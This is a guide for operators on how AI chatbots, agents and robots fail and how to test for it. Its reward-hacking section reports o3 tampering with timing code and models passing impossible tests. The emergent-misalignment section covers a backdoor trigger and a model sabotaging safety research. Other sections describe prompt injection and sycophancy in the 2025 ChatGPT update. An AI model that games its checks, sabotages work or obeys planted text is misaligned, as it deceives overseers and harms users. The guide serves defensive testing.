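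Today's agents can interfere with the scoring more directly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster. It found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned that answer and tampered with the timing so that the program appeared to run almost instantly. METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 0.7% on a larger set of general software tasks. One likely reason is that o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time, so a misunderstanding of the request does not fully explain the behaviour.

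Reward hacking also makes it hard to tell how capable a system is. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The model's behaviour was the same in both calculations, so the scoring decision alone changed the result about 24-fold. METR did not consider these figures robust. An operator who reads a vendor's test results therefore needs to know how the vendor looked for cheating and how it counted the runs where it found some.

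These were all tests, and a system might cheat less on an ordinary job with no visible score. But many deployed systems also pursue a measured goal, such as closed support tickets or satisfied customers. A 2025 update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, partly because OpenAI had trained it on their thumbs-up ratings. A kitchen robot rewarded whenever its camera showed an empty counter could earn the reward by pushing a knife onto the floor.

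One sign of reward hacking is a score that improves while an independent measure does not, as when an agent closes more tickets but the same customers keep coming back. Another is an agent that edits the tests, timers or logs used to judge it. Operators can test for reward hacking by setting a task that has no honest solution, so that any pass must be a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini did this in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing software tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks. Hiding the tests from the models reduced their pass rate to near zero, which suggests that operators should keep at least some checks out of the system's reach.

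### Guesses that look like knowledge

Language models sometimes invent a date, a source or a dose and state it as confidently as a real one. This is usually called "hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper with three authors at OpenAI, attributes it to how developers train and grade models.

Kalai and colleagues first explain errors about facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell because the same rules apply across many words, but one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. If a birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for telling it from a wrong date. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts after the first stage of training will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appeared once, the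 model should give wrong dates for at least about 20% of them. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, but most tests discourage this. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. The researchers found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

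They suggest telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

This is above zero only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. With t at 0.9, each error loses nine points, and the 10% guess would score 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 on average. For a question about a medicine dose, an operator might set t at 0.99, which makes the penalty 99 points.

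OpenAI's published comparison on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows how much the scoring matters. The last column below is calculated from OpenAI's figures with t at 0.5, so each error subtracts one point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Did not answer | Right-or-wrong score | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

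A leaderboard that ranks models only by how many answers they get right puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the other model. An unsupervised chatbot that answered like o4-mini would mislead far more people.

Wei Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* (2025) that a chatbot that declined to answer perhaps 30% of questions would quickly lose its users, so companies have a commercial reason to let it guess, whatever the benchmarks reward. This argument is strong for consumer products but weaker where a wrong answer could injure someone and the operator would be responsible.

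The penalty also works only if the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence did this poorly. A model that is 95% confident in an invented dose will still give it when the threshold is 90%. Long answers are harder to grade because one reply can contain twenty claims, two of them wrong, and a single threshold doesn't determine how to score the whole reply.

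Benchmarks are only one influence on training. OpenAI trained GPT-5-thinking-mini to leave half the questions unanswered, even though most leaderboards would penalise it for doing so. This suggests that better grading would help, but developers can train models this way without waiting for it.

An operator should be suspicious when a system gives exact details without a source, especially if the details change when someone asks again. The most direct test is to include some questions the system cannot answer, such as what a document it has never seen says, and count how often it invents a reply. The operator should measure accuracy on answerable questions separately, because a system that refuses every question would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones.

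### Narrow training with broad side effects

Operators often adapt a general model to their own work by training it further on a few thousand examples, which is called "fine-tuning". They then test whether the model has improved at that work. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics, violence or people. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored user could try. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were "misaligned", meaning that they expressed harmful or hostile views or gave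 dangerous advice. Some suggested that the bored user experiment with old medicines. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these eight questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%, which is a fairer estimate of how common the effect was.

In the experiment's control groups, a model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The code alone therefore could not explain the result. The misalignment depended on the assistant appearing to harm an unsuspecting user, and the model seems to have learned that role along with the code.

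The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and looked normal otherwise. An operator who tested that model without knowing the marker would have found nothing wrong.

Other teams have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports instead of code. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and saw the effect even in a model with only half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues, publishing their work in *Nature* in 2026, reported a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, so the problem persisted in a more capable model.

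Reward hacking can have the same result. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that was given information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

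These experiments used training data that the researchers had chosen to be harmful or easy to exploit, so they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning usually has this effect. Even the affected models gave mostly normal answers. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. But someone has to notice the problem first, and an operator who fine-tunes a customer-service model on old chat logs may not know how many contain bad or dishonest advice.

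The main warning sign is a change in the model's tone or advice on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. Operators can check for this by asking the same broad questions before and after fine-tuning, many times each, because a change that appears in 6% of replies is easy to miss in a handful. If the system will work as an agent, the operator should repeat the comparison on agent tasks, since Anthropic's model passed the chat-style tests.

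### Text that the system mistakes for an instruction

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email it opens as one long sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the operator and the user, but this is a learned tendency that the model's design doesn't guarantee. A sentence in a document can therefore change what the system does, even when the user only wanted a summary. Security researchers call this "prompt injection" when somebody plants the text. It can also happen by accident, for example when an agent reads an old email that asks its recipient to delete some files.

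An AI system may follow instructions it finds in the documents it reads. Tests often miss this because testers write the documents themselves and have no reason to put instructions in them. Once the system is in use, strangers write much of what it reads. A robot that takes instructions in words and reads labels or signs through its camera could have the same weakness.

The clearest sign that a system is following instructions in the text it reads is an action that nobody requested and that matches something in that text. An operator can test for this by putting harmless instructions into documents, such as a request to end the reply with a certain word, and counting how often the system follows them. A high count is a good reason not to deploy the system. A count of zero is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

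### Warning signs and tests

| Cause | Warning sign | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Minor failures that share a condition, such as heavy rain | Sort test cases and near misses by condition, and treat conditions with few cases as untested |
| Underspecification | New kinds of errors after an update, with the same test score | Run the old and new versions on recorded inputs and review the disagreements |
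| Reward hacking | The score rises but independent results do not, or the system edits its own checks | Set tasks with no honest solution and keep some checks hidden |
| Confident invention | Exact details without a source, which change when someone asks again | Mix in unanswerable questions and count the invented replies |
| Side effects of narrow training | A different tone or different advice on unrelated subjects | Ask broad questions many times before and after fine-tuning, and include agent tasks |
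| Text taken as an instruction | An action that nobody requested and that matches a document the system has just read | Put harmless instructions into test documents and count how often the system follows them |

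## How robots and their planning software endanger people nearby

A robot can injure a bystander who never gave it an instruction. An operator can look for such risks in advance by following one instruction as the robot senses its surroundings, plans its steps, moves, and touches things or people. At each stage, the operator asks what could go wrong and who is within reach.

### Following one instruction through a care home

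Suppose a care home uses a robot to fetch things for residents, and a nurse tells it, "Bring Mrs Clarke a cup of tea." Mrs Clarke is in bed. She shares a room with Mrs Patel, who has dementia and often walks around. The operator's first list might look like this:

| Stage | What could go wrong | Who is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera misses a walking stick in the corridor, or the software mistakes Mrs Patel for Mrs Clarke | Residents in the corridor, Mrs Patel |
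| Planning | The plan leaves hot tea on a table that both women can reach | Mrs Patel, visiting children |
| Movement | The arm tilts the cup over the bed, or swings into someone as the robot turns | Mrs Clarke, a nurse beside the bed |
| Contact | The robot bumps someone and spills the tea, traps a hand against the bed rail or falls onto the bed | Mrs Clarke, who cannot move away |

This method finds hazards that a list of dangerous objects would miss. Few people would put tea on such a list, but some care home residents can't swallow thin liquids safely and need thickened drinks. If the robot brings one of them ordinary tea by mistake, she could choke, even if the robot moves smoothly and touches nobody.

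The list also shows when one safeguard is not enough. The tea could scald someone because of a bad plan, a tilted cup or a collision. A better planner would prevent only the first, while a secure lid on the cup would help with all three.

The entries in the last column change during the day, so the operator should walk the robot's route at lunchtime and at night as well as during a quiet afternoon. For each person, the operator should note whether they could step back, call for help or understand a warning. The seven hazard categories in *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) help to catch what the walk misses: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity. Privacy is easy to forget, but a robot that brings tea while a nurse is washing Mrs Clarke harms her even if it never touches her.

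### Recognising danger through a camera

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well AI models recognise physical danger. They based their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, largely on American emergency-room records. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model has to choose the most likely injury from a list.

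Three leading models at the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, chose correctly in 92.3% of cases on average. The top models scored only 74% when the researchers proposed an action and asked whether it would remove the risk, reduce it, increase it or leave it unchanged. A robot that fetches things needs this second skill more, because it has to judge the effects of its own actions.

Written scenarios are also easier than what a robot deals with, because the text mentions the pill, which a robot would have to pick out from everything else in its camera image. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on short videos than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only modestly, but Google's own models generated the scenarios and the videos, which may have favoured it.

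The researchers also asked for the last moment when someone could prevent the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were within 0.75 seconds of the correct time on average. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 75 centimetres in that time, far enough to reach someone who had seemed to be at a safe distance.

Another part of the benchmark tested whether models respected a robot's physical limits. For example, the instructions might say that the robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, and the model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Pointing to a forbidden object counted as a violation. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% for the best model to 75% for the worst. For two of the best models, the shape and type of the gripper caused the most trouble, so a robot using one of them might try to pick up a full teapot that it can't hold securely.

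These scores are rough. The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 pictures, so a rate of 38.6% on the pictures has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The models date from September 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model further on only 200 examples, it had a lower violation rate than any of the leading models.

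However, many robots need small, fast models, and GPT-5-mini scored 20 points below GPT-5 at recognising risks in text. Whichever model the care home uses, the operator should test it on video from the home's own cameras, because a good score on written scenarios is weak evidence of what it will recognise in a corridor.

### Planning the steps

A robot that senses everything correctly can still plan something dangerous. Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark called DESPITE in April 2026 to measure how often this happens. They built its 12,279 tasks from injury records, a database of social norms and existing household-task benchmarks.

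For each task, the model receives a complete description of the scene, the goal and the actions available. The description includes facts such as "a child is near the table", but it doesn't identify which actions are dangerous. The model has to work that out and write a plan.

A program then checks the plan against fixed rules. It goes through the steps and adds to a danger counter whenever a step meets a danger condition. In the care home, one rule might be that putting hot tea on a table is dangerous if a resident with dementia can reach the table. A plan counts as safe if it achieves the goal and the counter is still at zero at the end. Many other benchmarks use an AI model to judge each plan, and the result can change from one run to the next. Fixed rules give the same result every time, but they can only detect dangers that somebody has written down.

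The main comparison covers 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks and uses three measures:

- **Feasibility (F)** is the share of tasks where the plan achieves the goal, whether or not it is safe.
- **Safety intention (SI)** is the share of tasks where the plan avoids every danger, whether or not it would work. To measure this, the program treats any impossible step as possible and checks whether the plan would then trigger a danger.
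- **Safety (S)** is the share of tasks where the plan achieves the goal and avoids every danger.

Zhang and colleagues found that the three are closely related:

**S ≈ F × SI**

For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, F is 0.996 and SI is 0.716, so the formula predicts a safe, workable plan for 71% of tasks (0.996 × 0.716), which matches the measured figure. The model produced dangerous plans for 28.3% of tasks. The team also gives this figure as 28.7%, which wrongly includes the 0.4% of tasks for which the model produced no workable plan.

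The close match for Gemini is weak evidence that the formula is accurate, because S and SI are almost the same when nearly every plan works. The formula is more informative for weaker planners, but less accurate. It predicts 27% for Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, while the measured figure is 21.6%. The formula's main use is to show an operator whether a planner fails because its plans don't work or because they are dangerous.

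The last column below subtracts S from F, which gives the share of tasks where the plan would work but is dangerous.

| Model | F | SI | S | Works but dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 21.6% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 28.3% |
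| GPT-5 (highest reasoning setting) | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 18.5% |

Almost none of the plans from the smallest model in the table work, so it almost never produces a dangerous plan that works. The 18 open models in the study ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised feasibility by about 27 percentage points but safety intention by only 4.5, and safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. An operator who replaces a small planner with a larger one may therefore get a robot that completes more tasks safely but also carries out more dangerous plans.

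Three commercial models that reason at length before answering, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting and two versions of Gemini, did clearly better, with safety intention between 71% and 81%. Neither reasoning nor being a commercial product explains their lead alone, because the open reasoning models stayed below 57%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, commercial models tested without reasoning, scored 50.3% and 54.5%. The companies publish too little about their training to establish why the three did better, and three models are a small sample.

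Plans were more often dangerous when safety required extra steps, such as checking how salty a dish is before adding salt. Models also handled social norms and privacy worse than physical dangers. GPT-5 planned safely on 87% of the tasks with a physical danger but 64% of those with a social one, such as interrupting a church service to make a delivery.

Irrelevant options also made the plans more dangerous. Adding up to 64 unnecessary actions to each of 50 tasks lowered GPT-5-mini's safety score by 22.9 points, though it still achieved nearly every goal. A robot would face many more irrelevant objects and choices in a care home than in most tests.

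These percentages don't measure how often a robot would injure someone. The team picked the 1,044 tasks because other models had struggled with them, some of the dangers are minor, such as an oversalted dish, and the models date from November 2025. Even on a sample of the easier tasks, though, two large models, Kimi-K2 and Mistral Large, produced safe, workable plans only 60% and 64% of the time.

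It's also uncertain whether a real robot would do better or worse than the planning models did on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues argue that it would do worse, because it must first recognise what the benchmark describes in words. But a real robot may also have separate software that checks each plan and blocks dangerous ones, which the benchmark didn't include.

### Moving without hitting anything

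Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly, without a written plan that a person or program could check. Most benchmarks for these models record whether the robot finished the task but not what it hit on the way.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added eight types of safety check to two popular simulated benchmarks, one with a robot arm at a table and one with a robot in a kitchen. For example, a robot fails if it presses on furniture with more than 200 newtons of force, pushes a nearby object more than 5 millimetres or tilts something it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. The team applied only the checks that made sense for each task, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack without failing.

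At the table, 15 models completed more than 90% of their tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs failed a safety check. In the kitchen, 38% to 56% of each model's successful runs were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate in the kitchen, at 81.9%, so a buyer who compared only success rates would have chosen it, but it ranked sixth of nine for safety.

When a robot pushed too hard, the excess force typically lasted no more than 200 milliseconds, which is too short for a nurse watching the robot to react.

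Many of these failures would hurt nobody. Moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres is harmless, and some tasks may be impossible without breaking a rule. In one kitchen task that involved taking an object out of a drawer, every successful run by every model failed a check. Training can also reduce the problem. Fan and colleagues trained one model on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. Its share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%.

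A robot can move smoothly and still do the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of simulated scenes that require the same movement, which is harmless in one scene and dangerous in the other. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into either an ordinary slot or a power socket. They trained four models only on safe demonstrations. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous ones.

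After this training, a model called π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. In 61% of the dangerous runs, it reached the point where harm was imminent, which means that many of the runs ended without harm only because the robot was too clumsy to finish the task. An operator who saw only the 33% completion rate might mistake this clumsiness for caution.

The same thing happened with a real robot arm. Chen and colleagues asked it to hand things to a soft mannequin of a baby, 100 times for each instruction. It completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the hazardous ones. After they also trained it on examples of the robot refusing dangerous requests, it completed 83% of the safe handovers and none of the hazardous ones. In simulation, however, the refusals were less dependable when the safe and dangerous scenes looked nearly alike. Handing ordinary tea to Mrs Clarke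 looks almost the same as handing it to a resident who could choke on it.

The scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contain no people. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where a robot arm has to work around a simulated human hand holding an object. The best model at each of three difficulty levels completed 51% to 61% of its runs without breaking a safety rule. At the hardest level, the leading model, π0.5, had a collision in 10% of its runs. Many of the other failures in the benchmark were harmless, such as an arm that hesitated until time ran out or picked up the wrong bowl.

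A conventional motion planner completed 87% of the same runs without a collision, so most of the runs could be completed safely. But the planner was given information about the scene that the models had to get from images, and nobody can give a care home robot the exact position of every hand in the room.

Simulations also leave out much of what makes contact dangerous. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator smooths out short, sharp impacts, so its force readings may be wrong. Cui and colleagues note that simulation cannot fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people. A simulated hand follows a programmed path, but Mrs Clarke might reach for the cup before the arm has stopped. Real-world tests are still small. When Fan and colleagues tried a low-cost robot arm, 4 of its 26 successful runs were unsafe.

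### Robots that have struck people

Several humanoid robots have hit or kicked people in public, but news reports rarely establish what was controlling them. A person may have been steering the robot remotely, the robot may have been replaying a fixed routine, or a trained model may have generated the movement. An operator needs to know which, because retraining a model will not fix a programmed routine. More than one explanation can apply, since a robot may use a trained model to keep its balance while it performs a fixed dance.

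In a video that spread in June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid in a clown wig kicked a young boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff reacted slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026).

Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, writes that the boy had leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick, and that such shows feature programmed moves. Newsbomb's *Κίνα* describes the cause of the kick as unclear, but reports that the robot stumbled, regained its balance and carried on with its routine. The kick was therefore probably choreographed, although none of these reports confirms this or rules out remote control.

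If the kick was choreographed, the robot may have performed it exactly as its programmers intended. The failure was that a child could stand within reach of its leg and the robot did not stop. There had also been a warning in March, when, Lim reports, another G1 injured a child with its arm during a dance routine at a festival in Shanxi. An adequate hazard list for either show would have included a child stepping forward for a better look.

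In September 2026, a humanoid robot in China kicked its own developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He avoided a second kick and was not hurt, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026), which cites Reuters. The report does not establish why the robot kicked him. It finished with something like a bow, which would fit a choreographed routine, but a person could also have triggered the kick with the remote. Anyone holding a robot's stop control should stand out of its reach, because if the remote was the only way to stop this robot, the first kick left the developer unable to do so.

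Adevărul also describes a robot called Syoma, which an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, used to attract and advise customers. After a customer pushed it, the robot moved towards him and made several kicking movements before employees intervened. The cause is unknown. The movements could have come from the robot's programming, from sensors that detected the push or from a person controlling it remotely, although the footage spread as evidence that the robot had fought back. A shop that puts a robot among customers should still expect somebody to push it, and should test how the robot responds.

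Much simpler robots can also injure people. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot arm at a tournament in Moscow gripped and broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. Chess officials said that the boy had moved too soon, without waiting for the arm to finish. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said that the robot had played many exhibition games without injuring anyone. The arm closed its gripper on the boy's finger where a chess piece was supposed to be, which could happen without a faulty AI model.

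### How hard a robot hits

The energy of a moving robot depends on its mass and, even more, on its speed:

**energy of movement = ½ × mass × speed²**

A G1 robot weighs about 32 kilograms, according to Newsbomb. At 2 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, it has ½ × 32 × 2² = 64 joules of kinetic energy. At twice the speed it would have four times as much, 256 joules, so an operator can reduce the danger considerably by slowing the robot down.

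A fall can release more energy than a collision at walking pace:

**energy of a fall = mass × 9.81 × drop in height**

The drop is how many metres the robot's centre of mass falls, and 9.81 is the strength of gravity. If the same robot's centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases 32 × 9.81 × 0.6 = 188 joules, almost three times as much as the collision. A two-legged robot is therefore a hazard to the person beside it even when it is standing still. Cutting its power may not help, because it needs its motors to stay upright. NDTV reports that a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped, fell and then kicked towards the performers around it.

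The person does not always absorb all of this energy. If the robot hits someone who is free to move, it pushes them along, and part of the energy goes into that motion. Assuming that the two move together after the impact, the energy left to injure the person or damage the robot is

**½ × (m₁ × m₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂) × speed²**

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the robot and the person. For a 20-kilogram child and the 32-kilogram robot at 2 metres per second, that is about 25 joules. For a 60-kilogram adult it is about 42 joules. If the person is against a wall and can't move, it is the full 64 joules, and the robot may keep pushing after the impact. That's why the care home's list includes the bed rail, the walls and the gaps behind doors.

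The force also depends on the robot's stopping distance, since the average force equals the energy divided by that distance. If padding and soft tissue stop the robot over 10 centimetres, 64 joules produce an average force of 640 newtons. If a hard edge hits bone and the robot stops in 1 centimetre, the average force is 6,400 newtons.

These figures are for the whole robot, and a limb can move much faster than the body. A hypothetical leg with a moving mass of 4 kilograms and a speed of 6 metres per second would carry 72 joules, more than the whole robot at walking pace. Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object, but the force varies with the stopping distance.

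The area of contact determines how concentrated the force is. A force of 100 newtons from a flat foot of 50 square centimetres puts 2 newtons on each square centimetre of skin. If the same force comes through 1 square centimetre at the corner of a metal finger, the pressure is 50 times higher. If it comes through the tips of a fork the robot is holding, the pressure is higher still. An operator therefore has to consider the objects a robot will carry as well as the robot itself.

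A push that bruises a thigh could blind an eye or injure a throat, so robot safety standards set separate limits for different parts of the body. Lim reports that experts warn a kick with the G1's force can cause a young child severe pain and may damage internal organs. Many care home residents have thin skin and brittle bones, so a limit that protects a healthy factory worker may not protect them.

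For each possible contact on the hazard list, the operator should therefore write down the moving mass, its top speed, the smallest hard surface that could touch someone, the part of the body it would hit, and whether anything behind the person would trap them. Some of these details are easy to overlook. For example, when the robot puts a cup on Mrs Clarke's bedside table, its arm moves at the height of her face.

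## How chatbots and software agents harm people without touching them

A chatbot can harm people without physical contact if someone acts on what it writes, or if it changes accounts, records or services that people depend on. If the care home also used an AI system in its office, the system could harm Mrs Clarke by giving a new carer wrong advice about her tablets, or by deleting the record that lists them.

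Bad advice does no damage until a person follows it, which adds a step to the earlier formula for expected harm:

**expected harm per conversation = chance of a dangerous reply × chance that someone acts on it × severity**

An experienced nurse will probably ignore bad advice about a medicine, but a child or someone in a crisis is more likely to follow it. Chatbots are more likely to give bad advice in long conversations. Agreeing with whatever the user believes can make a chatbot more likely to give bad advice and the user more likely to follow it.

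### When someone acts on a reply

In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's replies led him to delay medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

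Both are allegations, but they suggest different tests. Testers naturally look for replies that recommend something dangerous. They should also describe an emergency to the system and check whether its reply makes the problem sound as if it can wait.

The injured person may never have used the chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate is suing separately in a California state court. In April 2026, a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside hers. The judge ruled only on whether the suits overlapped too much, not on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

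### Why long conversations carry more risk

The longer someone talks to a chatbot, the more likely they are to receive a dangerous reply, even if its replies never get worse. If one reply in 1,000 to a distressed user is dangerous, independently of the others, a conversation with 20 replies has a 2% chance of containing at least one. Someone who talks to the chatbot every day for months might receive 3,000 replies, which raises the chance to 95%.

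The rate can also rise during a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

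OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail. A likely reason is that a language model produces each reply from all the text that precedes it. Early on, that text is mostly the developer's instructions and one question. After several hundred messages, it is mostly the conversation, including the model's own earlier replies, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. After a week of replies in the role of a sympathetic friend who never objects, another sympathetic reply fits the text better than an objection.

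Danger can also build up across messages that look harmless individually, and a filter that checks each message separately will miss it. In 2026, OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which give the model notes on relevant context. It reported that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases about harming others. Evaluators gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note could affect how the model treats a user later.

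OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and a 5% failure rate on hard cases could still affect many people. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes newer tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

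An operator who tests a chatbot with a single question and answer checks its safeguards only where they are strongest. A better test sends the same critical message at the start of a conversation, after 50 messages and after 500, and repeats each version many times. The earlier messages should resemble what real users write, including affection, anger and attempts to change the subject.

### The ChatGPT update that agreed too much

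Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. It is dangerous when it encourages a user to act on a harmful idea. OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically says he can now drive around the clock. A friendly, curious reply could encourage him to drive.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

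In training, OpenAI scores the model's replies on several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially judged that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

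A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, then

**total score = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating**

In an invented example, a careful reply gets a main score of 8 and a user rating of 4, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the careful reply scores higher, 7.2 to 5.8. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6. The two tie at 37.5%, so a developer who raises the weight of user ratings in small steps may see little difference until training starts to favour flattery.

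Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial had the same weakness as the new training signal, because both measured whether people liked the replies. None of the tests that could hold back a release measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. They reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they had not identified sycophancy as the cause. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" by trusting its favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

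The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

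The episode lasted about five days, which is short for a fault that every test had missed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to it. The flattery was obvious enough that users complained. A model that had become slightly too willing to agree with frightened or angry people might have stayed in service much longer.

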